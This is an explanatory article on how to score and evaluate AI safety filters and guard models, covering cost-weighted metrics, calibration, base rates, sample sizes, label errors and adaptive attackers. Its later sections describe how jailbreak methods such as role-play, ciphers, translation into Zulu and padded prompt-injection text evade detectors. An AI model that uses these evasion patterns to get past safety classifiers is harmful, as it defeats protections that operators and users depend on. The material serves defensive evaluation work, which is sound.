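The objection is stronger for safety filters, for which plausible values of R are often much higher than 19, but it doesn't rule out averaging. Flores and colleagues reran the example and averaged the loss only over thresholds from 5% to 20%. The sensitive test then came first, and the ranking matched the one by net benefit at 5%, except that treating everyone fell one place, behind the specific test. Treating everyone does well at a 5% threshold but has no net benefit at 20%, so a range that includes 20% should lower its score.

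### Hand's choice of a distribution

Hand's H-measure, which averages over the same distribution of c for every classifier, is

H = 1 − (average loss) / (average loss of a classifier that cannot tell the classes apart),

so it runs from 0 for a useless classifier to 1 for a perfect one. For each c it uses the best threshold on the classifier's ROC curve, whatever number the classifier attaches to it. The scores therefore don't have to be calibrated.

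An average of this kind can show differences that don't appear at a single threshold. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues compared two simple classifiers on 221 medical cases. One made 49 errors and the other 50, but their H-measures were 0.48 and 0.37, because the first classifier's ROC curve was better at most other thresholds.

Hand considered an even spread over c and rejected it, because few real problems make extreme costs as likely as moderate ones. Hand instead proposed a default of Beta(2,2), a symmetric hump with density 6c(1 − c), but called this choice arbitrary and recommended that anyone who knows something about the costs also use their own distribution. The default suits a refusal filter less well than the even spread, because it puts about 0.1% of its weight on values of R between 50 and 1,000, even less than the Brier score does.

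Researchers soon ran into this problem with very unbalanced data, in one case with a base rate of 2.4% and in another 0.032%. In response, *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) proposed a new default, Beta(π₁ + 1, π₀ + 1), where π₁ is the share of positives and π₀ the share of negatives. Hand and Anagnostopoulos write that it reduces to Beta(2, 2) on balanced data, but the formula gives Beta(1.5, 1.5).

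The new distribution peaks at c = π₁. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, the peak is at R = 999, which sounds about right for a dangerous harm. But the distribution is so wide that only about 4% of its weight falls between R = 50 and R = 1,000, and a quarter falls below R = 1. Hand and Anagnostopoulos also considered Beta(2, 1/π₁), which has the same peak and would put about 74% of its weight in that range. They rejected it because swapping the labels of the two classes doesn't produce its mirror image. Filter A ranks above B under the distribution they adopted, but below it under the one they rejected.

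Placing the peak at the base rate is also questionable, because it would give spam and weapons requests the same most likely value of R if each made up one request in 1,000. Flores and colleagues see no principled reason to treat the base rate as an estimate of the error costs.

An operator can put the peak elsewhere with Hand and Anagnostopoulos's formula, which takes a best guess for c and a number k that controls how tightly the weight is concentrated around that guess. With a guess of R = 300 and k = 1,000, roughly 90% of the weight falls between 120 and 640. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) applies Beta weights to the Brier score in a similar way. Flores and colleagues point out that choosing such weights requires experts to say how spread out the distribution should be. This is difficult, because few safety teams could explain why k should be 1,000 and not 100.

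### Scoring only the plausible range

Flores and colleagues ask the operator only for a lowest and a highest plausible c, called a and b, and spread the weight evenly between them. Their bounded Brier score needs no integration. The evaluator clips each score to the range, so that anything below a becomes a and anything above b becomes b, and clips the labels 0 and 1 in the same way. With the half included,

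average loss = [mean of (y − clipped s)² − mean of (y − clipped y)²] / (2(b − a)).

For R between 50 and 200, a is 1/201 (about 0.005) and b is 1/51 (about 0.020). Filter A's calibrated scores are 0.057 and 0.0004, so clipping changes them to b and a. The 600 harmful requests that A catches and the harmless requests that it lets through now have scores equal to their clipped labels, so they add no loss. Each of the 400 misses adds (1 − a)² − (1 − b)², which is about 0.0289, and each of the 9,990 false alarms adds b² − a², about 0.00036. The total for the million requests is 15.16. Dividing by a million and by 2(b − a) gives an average loss of 0.000518.

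| Range for R | Filter A | Filter B | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 200 | 518 | 934 | 988 |
| 500 to 2,000 | 412 | 225 | 999 |

The losses are in millionths per request. In the lower range, A removes 48% of the loss and B removes 5%. B's small gain comes from values of R above 111, where it is worth running. Below that, the calculation assumes that the operator ignores its flags. In the higher range, A removes 59% and B removes 78%. The filters' full Brier scores were almost the same, but their bounded scores differ widely in each range and rank the better filter first.

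A bounded log loss works the same way, but it replaces the squared errors with logarithmic ones, divides by the logarithm of the ratio of the highest R to the lowest, and doesn't need the factor of one half. It spreads its weight evenly over log R instead of over c.

In the tamoxifen example, Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast-cancer risk over treatment thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. Two were logistic regressions, one of which used breast density. The other two were versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They modified one of these to use an internal decision threshold of 2% during training.

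| Model | AUC | Brier score | Log loss | Bounded Brier | Bounded log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic, with density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, 2% threshold | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

The modified model has by far the worst Brier score and log loss over all thresholds, but the best bounded scores. Its bounded Brier score is 18% lower than the others'. The logistic regression with density has the highest AUC. The bounded scores appear not to be divided by the width of the range, but this affects all four models equally. Flores and colleagues report that the order holds if the limits of the range move moderately. The comparison uses one dataset, and the winning model was trained with this range in mind,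 so the result shows that such reversals happen but not how often.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The Brier score, log loss and their bounded versions all treat the classifier's score as a probability, but guard models' scores are often poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets and found them overconfident. It measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

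Even a low calibration error would not be enough for a filter with a high R. An operator has to tell a 0.5% chance of harm from a 2% chance, because the first corresponds to an R of about 200 and the second to an R of about 50. *CorrectGuard* computes calibration error with ten groups, each 10 percentage points wide, so both probabilities fall in the same group.

Overconfident scores can make a good filter worse than no filter. Suppose that filter A gave the same requests scores of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.057 and 0.0004. Its ROC curve, AUC and H-measure would stay the same. But an operator who treated the scores as probabilities would block every request once R passed 99, because even the low score would then be above the threshold. The average loss for R between 50 and 200 would rise from 518 millionths to about 2,900 millionths, three times the loss with no filter.

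Unlike the full score, the bounded score doesn't penalize a classifier for overconfidence that could never affect a decision. Clipping makes predicted probabilities of 0.057 and 0.99 equivalent if both lie above the range. The classifier has to place requests on the correct side of the range, but its probabilities need to be accurate only inside it.

How an evaluator should handle poor calibration depends on how the operator will set the threshold. If the operator will use the raw scores as probabilities, the evaluator should score them as they are, so that the result reflects the bad decisions that poor calibration will cause. If the operator will tune the threshold on labelled data, the evaluator should recalibrate the scores first, preferably on separate data. Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling helped more with responses and contextual calibration helped more with prompts.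 Temperature scaling softens all of a model's probabilities with a single factor. Contextual calibration corrects for the model's tendency to favour one label even when the input contains no information.

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) compares the two ways of setting a threshold for software that routes support tickets or passes them to a person. Thresholds chosen on separate data lowered the estimated cost for all four trained classifiers. A fixed threshold derived from the costs alone sent every ticket to a person in seven set-ups with prompted language models. These models' confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right, and recalibration can't add the missing information.

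### When the range contains the crossing point

The remaining objection is that both the range and the way the weight is spread within it are arbitrary. In the two ranges above, the spread can't change which filter has the lower average loss, because A has the lower loss at every R from 50 to 200 and B does at every R from 500 to 2,000. The spread can change the result in the phishing team's range of 50 to 1,000, because the two filters' losses cross at R = 300.

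The choice of scoring rule depends on which of the two costs is uncertain. When c is small, a miss costs almost exactly 1 in the bounded scores, and the cost of a false alarm varies. Flores and colleagues list a fixed cost of a miss among their method's assumptions. This suits their example of patients who agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. A safety team, by contrast, usually has a fair idea of the cost of a wrongful refusal but doesn't know how much damage a missed attack would do, so it may want to hold the cost of a false alarm at 1 and let the cost of a miss vary.

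| Spread of the weight from R = 50 to 1,000 | Cost held roughly fixed | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over c | A miss | 499 | 819 |
| Even over log R | A miss | 460 | 601 |
| Even over log R | A false alarm | 136,800 | 123,300 |
| Even over R | A false alarm | 220,000 | 150,600 |

The first two rows are in millionths per request, and the last two count false alarms per million requests. Filter A ranks higher if the cost of a miss is fixed, and filter B ranks higher if the cost of a false alarm is fixed. The two middle rows use the same range and spread of R. An even spread over c also heavily favours low values of R, with half of its weight below about 96.

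If the team knows the cost of a false alarm but has to set a threshold before it learns how bad a miss is, only its average R matters. That average is 317 for an even spread over log R and 525 for an even spread over R, so B is the better choice in both cases, though only narrowly in the first. A team that can't defend one spread over another shouldn't choose a filter based on the average. It should report that the filters cross at R = 300 and look for evidence about whether its own R is above or below that.

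### From deployment to rule

The last column of the table uses the 1-in-1,000 traffic for the filters. For the reward models, half of the responses are acceptable.

| Deployment | Scoring rule | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal filter, R agreed | Expected loss or net benefit at that R | A at R = 100, B at R = 1,000 |
| Refusal filter with a binding cap on false alarms | Recall at the allowed FPR | A at 1%, B at 10% |
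| Misuse detector with K reviews | Precision among the top K | A at K = 5,000, B at K = 100,000 |
| Refusal filter, R in a range without a crossing | Average loss over the range, such as the bounded Brier score | A for 50 to 200, B for 500 to 2,000 |
| Refusal filter, R in a range with a crossing | Loss at several values of R, reported with the crossing point | Depends on which side of 300 R lies |
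| Reward model that picks the best of N responses | Share of acceptable picks at that N, weighted by damage if some errors are much worse | B at N = 2, A at N = 16 |

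## Estimating the score on data that resemble deployment

At R = 100, filter A beats having no filter only if its false positive rate (FPR) on real traffic is below 6%. The examples so far assume its FPR is 1%, but an evaluator has to estimate it from a test set. If the test set differs from real traffic, the evaluator can choose the wrong filter even with the right scoring rule.

### Reweighting to the real base rate

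Suppose that an evaluator tests filter A on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. It flags 300 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones, a precision of 98%. To find the precision on traffic with one harmful request in 1,000, the evaluator can weight each prompt by its class's share of traffic divided by its class's share of the test set. A harmful prompt then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and a harmless one gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998, so the precision is

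(300 × 0.002) / (300 × 0.002 + 5 × 1.998) = 0.6 / 10.59 = 0.057.

The same calculation with recall and FPR is

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR).

The weights also work for estimating the expected loss. An evaluator could instead discard harmful items until the base rate matches deployment, but this wastes data. Abbasi and colleagues discarded items this way in an earlier version of their study of hijacked agents, and one detector's confidence interval at a 2% attack rate was 2.46 times as wide as with weights.

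Reweighting fails when the harmless test items differ in kind from harmless traffic. The logistic regression with an AUC of 0.879 in that study flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives, which made up 27% of the harmless test sessions. If only 5% of an operator's harmless sessions are hard negatives, the FPR is

0.95 × 0.118 + 0.05 × 0.387 = 0.131,

compared with 0.192 on the test set. At a 2% attack rate, precision rises from 0.076 to 0.107. An operator can make this correction if the evaluator reports an FPR for each kind of harmless item, but must also label a random sample of its own traffic to learn how common each kind is.

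XSTest and PHTest both test whether a model overreacts to harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito", but they can give very different results. The guard model WildGuard flags 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, according to Choi and colleagues, but 23% of those in PHTest, according to *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026).

Reweighting also can't correct for a change in what counts as harmful. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies classifiers that decide only the cases they are confident about. In one experiment, the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, and precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting restored precision to 0.935, but the system then decided only 45.5% of cases. When the correct answers changed but the requests did not, as might happen after an operator adopts a stricter policy, there was no change in the requests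 for reweighting to correct, and only new labels helped.

### How many prompts a test needs

Five false alarms on 500 harmless prompts give an FPR of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. An FPR in that range would produce roughly 3,000 to 23,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. If the true FPR were 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in n prompts would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995. With one false alarm, the evaluator needs about 4,740 prompts to show the same thing. Even a filter with a true FPR of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 3,000 prompts, so an evaluator should plan for a much larger test.

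A classifier that raises no false alarms on a small test can therefore still have low precision in deployment. The word-counting classifier that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, so its measured precision was 1. Its true FPR could still be as high as 0.4%, and they calculate that its precision could be as low as 0.77 if 2% of sessions were attacks. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, its precision could be about 0.16.

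A precise estimate of recall requires many harmful prompts. Even with 100, a measured recall of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.50 to 0.70. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, finding 100 in random traffic means labelling about 100,000 prompts. It is usually more practical to measure the FPR on random traffic and recall on a separate collection of harmful prompts, then combine the two using the real base rate.

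### Comparing two filters on the same prompts

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with a different sample of prompts. The evaluator draws 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts from the test set with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then calculates each filter's expected loss on the draw. After 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences in loss between the two filters form the confidence interval. The comparison is paired because both filters get the same prompts in every draw.

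Suppose filter B flags every test prompt that filter A flags, plus 45 more harmless prompts and 150 more harmful ones. If one in 1,000 requests is harmful, the approximate results per million requests are as follows.

| R | B's loss minus A's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59,910 | 35,000 to 85,000 |
| 300 | −90 | −28,000 to 28,000 |
| 1,000 | −210,090 | −257,000 to −163,000 |

The test is large enough to choose A at R = 100 and B at R = 1,000. But the crossing point, estimated earlier at 300, could be anywhere from about 210 to 400, so a team with R = 350 would need more data to choose.

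Pairing helps most when two filters make mistakes on the same prompts, as two versions of one filter often do. If the old version flags 50 of 500 harmless prompts and the new one flags 40 of those 50 and no others, the paired interval for the reduction in FPR is 2 ± 1.2 percentage points. An evaluator who treated the results as separate samples would get 2 ± 3.5 points and couldn't tell whether the new version was better.

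If a filter raises no false alarms on the test set, it raises none in any bootstrap draw, so the interval for its FPR has no width. The evaluator should then use the exact bound from the previous section. Near-copies among the prompts also make the bootstrap interval too narrow. For example, the 500 SAA prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues used all contain the same request and differ mainly in the suffix. In such cases the evaluator should draw whole groups of related prompts. Abbasi and colleagues did this for the agent benchmark AgentDojo, drawing from 117 groups of sessions that each shared a user task.

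### Recalibrating the scores

An operator who uses scores as probabilities has to recalibrate them on labelled traffic that the classifier was not trained on. Temperature scaling, which *UniGuard* (2026) applies to several guard models, can correct overconfidence. For example, halving the log-odds turns a score of 0.99 into 0.91 and leaves 0.50 unchanged. But temperature scaling can't correct for a new base rate, which should move every score in the same direction.

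If the base rate changes from π to π′ and each class otherwise stays the same, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)],

where the odds are p/(1 − p). Roitman gives the example of a classifier for social media posts that was calibrated when 20% of posts were unsafe and still runs after the share has risen to 35%. The factor is 2.15, so a score of 0.50 should become 0.68.

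Safety filters usually need a correction in the other direction. Filter A's two scores are 0.984 and 0.288 when it is calibrated on a balanced test set. For traffic with one harmful request in 1,000, dividing the odds by 999 corrects them to 0.057 and 0.0004. An operator with R = 100 who skipped this correction would block every request, because even the lower score, 0.288, is far above the threshold of 0.0099.

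A guard model's design can also include an assumed base rate. Lek and colleagues' model, LLaDA-Guard, compares how likely a text is under the labels "safe" and "unsafe", then converts the result to a probability by assuming that both labels are equally common. If its scores are calibrated under that assumption, an operator with one harmful request in 1,000 should set the threshold at 0.91 for R = 100 and at 0.50 for R = 1,000.

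Roitman cites a finding that 50 labelled examples from the new data can restore most of a classifier's lost calibration. So few examples are unlikely to help when harm is rare, since 50 random requests from the 1-in-1,000 traffic have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones. The operator should label more of the requests that score near the threshold. Even this takes many labels, because if 10 of 1,000 requests with a score of 0.01 are harmful, the true share could be from 0.5% to 1.8%, which corresponds to an R between about 55 and 200.

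When Abbasi and colleagues tested a logistic regression on sessions from an unfamiliar domain, its FPR rose to between 50% and 72%. They then used 200 unlabelled sessions to reset the threshold to restore the original alert rate, which reduced the FPR to between 22% and 31%. In a similar test at a 2% attack rate, a neural network's recall fell to between 12% and 27%. Matching the alert rate limits the workload, but it can't fix a classifier that no longer ranks sessions correctly.

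Lek and colleagues recently tested 13 guard models on seven datasets and found large calibration errors. The average expected calibration error ranged from 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard to 25.8% for the smallest Granite Guardian model. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest average precision but a calibration error of 13.8%. Llama Guard 4 had an unremarkable calibration error of 12.7%, but its log loss was more than 2.5 times the next highest, which suggests that it made some very confident mistakes.

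Calibration error varies widely around these averages. WildGuard's error is 2.1% on one of the seven datasets and 23.8% on another. Choi and colleagues' model ExpGuard has an error of 5.4% on prompts from their own test set and 14.4% on those from Aegis 2.0. Liu and colleagues found that the first Llama Guard had an error of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from another chatbot, Solar, so an operator who replaces the chatbot should check the filter's calibration again. The three studies report errors of 19.8%, 8.0% and 5.6% for WildGuard on ToxicChat prompts, so readers shouldn't compare calibration errors across papers. The studies may have used different versions of the data or extracted the probabilities differently.

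### Wrong labels

If a share m of the supposedly harmless test items is really harmful, the evaluator measures

measured FPR = (1 − m) × FPR + m × recall.

If an evaluator samples the 1-in-1,000 traffic and assumes that all of it is harmless, m = 0.001. Filter A's measured FPR rises only slightly, from 1% to 1.06%. But a filter with a recall of 0.90 and a true FPR of 0.01% would have a measured FPR of 0.10%, ten times too high, and about nine in ten of its apparent false alarms would be correct detections.

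Such errors make the better detector more likely to fail the test for an FPR below 0.1%. A sample of 3,000 requests from this traffic contains three harmful ones on average. When a sample contains exactly three, a filter that never raises a false alarm has a 0.1% chance of passing if its recall is 0.90, but a 6.4% chance if its recall is 0.60.

The remedy is to review every apparent false alarm again. A strict filter raises few, so this takes little work. When comparing two filters, reviewers should recheck every item that either one flagged, without knowing which filter flagged it. Harmful items that both filters missed may still be labeled harmless, which can make recall look too high.

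The opposite mistake distorts recall. Suppose reviewers label a million requests and wrongly mark only 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful. About half of the requests labelled harmful are then harmless, and filter A's measured recall falls from 0.60 to 0.31.

Few safety datasets have labels that accurate. Choi and colleagues had three language models label their test set, then had bank employees check the financial part. Cohen's kappa for agreement on prompts was 0.89, which would mean disagreement on about 1 in 18 if half of the prompts were harmful. The employees saw the models' labels while deciding, which may have raised the agreement. When building the dataset, Choi and colleagues discarded the 4.8% of generated prompts on which no two models chose the same category. This removes doubtful labels, but also ambiguous cases that a deployed filter will have to decide. *Triaging Threats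 to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) instead relabels 32,460 items from nine datasets under one set of categories, using several language models and human judges for disputed cases.

An evaluator can also remove suspicious items and check whether the result changes. Tehabsim and colleagues removed WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak from their harmless set, and the false positive rates barely changed. Obvious attacks in that set therefore don't explain why thresholds set on curated prompts flagged too many real prompts.

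### Attackers who adapt

A recall of 0.90 on last month's harmful requests overstates protection if blocked attackers switch to methods that the filter misses. Suppose that 80% of harmful requests are direct, 15% use role-play and 5% use a cipher. Filter A catches 60% of each kind. Filter B catches 98% of direct requests, 70% of role-play and 22% of ciphers, or 90% of harmful requests overall.

At R = 1,000, B is a much better filter than A on this mix. But once about 31% of attackers have switched to ciphers, A has the lower loss. If all of them switch, B's loss is about 880,000 per million requests, compared with 410,000 for A. An attacker can also try several methods in turn, although an operator that monitors accounts may notice the failed attempts.

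Real detectors have such gaps. On the chat model Llama-2, the detector MTK catches an average of 57% of attacks across twelve families at the 5% setting, but only 3.4% of harmful requests translated into Zulu. Tehabsim and colleagues tried to close another gap by replacing 200 of MTK's 1,600 stored examples with prompts resembling SAA attacks. On Llama-3, recall for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, recall fell from 43.8% to 32.4% for SAA and from 47.2% to 9.5% on average for the others. An evaluator who retested only the family that a developer had tried to fix could miss most of the loss in recall.

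None of those attackers had adapted to the detectors. Abbasi and colleagues simulated a simple adaptation by adding 1,200 characters to the text that an attacker plants for an agent to read. Recall fell from 0.771 to 0.033 for their logistic regression and from 0.682 to zero for a neural network, because both had learned to associate short tool outputs with attacks. Abbasi and colleagues didn't test whether the longer attacks would still hijack an agent. Of the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, only one included attackers who adapt.

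Disguising a request can also make it easier to detect. Choi and colleagues found that some guard models flagged harmful prompts from specialised fields more often after a jailbreak had disguised them. They suspect the models reacted to the form of the attack. A test containing only known jailbreaks may therefore overstate recall on plain requests.

Whether A or B ranks higher can depend on how an evaluator combines recall across attack families. The third row below assumes that a missed cipher attack does 20 times as much damage as any other miss, perhaps because people who use ciphers are more skilled.

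| Summary of recall | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by share of current attacks | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Plain average over families | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Weighted by share and severity | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Worst family | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Severity-weighted recall is the share of potential damage that a filter prevents, assuming that stopping a request prevents all the damage it would cause. In the earlier example of spam and weapons advice, both filters had a recall of 0.60. The filter that caught every weapons request has a severity-weighted recall of 0.98, and the one that missed them all has 0.03. But this measure still assumes that attackers don't change their methods.

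Recall on the worst family is a more cautious estimate, but it can be too pessimistic if that family's method is hard to use or spoils the chatbot's answer. It is also sensitive to noise. If a filter catches 70% of every family and the test has twelve families with 50 prompts each, the lowest measured recall will be around 59% on average. MTK's recall of 24.3% for one family on Llama-2 comes from only 37 prompts, and its confidence interval runs from about 12% to 41%.

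Attackers can usually change their method more easily than their goal. Someone who wants weapons advice may switch from role-play to a cipher, but is unlikely to settle for help with spam. A reasonable compromise is to take the classifier's lowest recall across practical methods for each kind of harm, then weight the kinds of harm by frequency and severity. Readers can do this only if the evaluator reports recall for each combination of harm and method.

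### What an evaluation should report

Abbasi and colleagues and Tehabsim and colleagues each end with recommendations for evaluators, many of which apply to any safety classifier. To let readers apply their own costs and base rate, an evaluation should include:

- The number of harmful and harmless items flagged at several thresholds, including strict ones, or preferably the score and label of every item. Abbasi and colleagues published every output and score from the language-model monitor they tested.
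- The source of the test items, the harmful share, and a separate FPR for each kind of harmless item.
- Confidence intervals for recall and FPR, with an exact upper bound where there were no false alarms, and the number of distinct requests behind any near-copies.
- The data used to set each threshold, and the FPR that this threshold then produced on separate real traffic.
- The base rate that the scores assume, and how often items that score near likely thresholds are actually harmful.
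- The labelling policy, the agreement between labellers, the number of ambiguous items removed, and the result of rechecking apparent false alarms.
- Recall and the number of items for each kind of harm and attack method, and whether the attackers could adapt to the filter.
- For two classifiers, the number of harmful and harmless items that only one of them flagged, the R at which their losses cross for a stated base rate, and an interval for that R.
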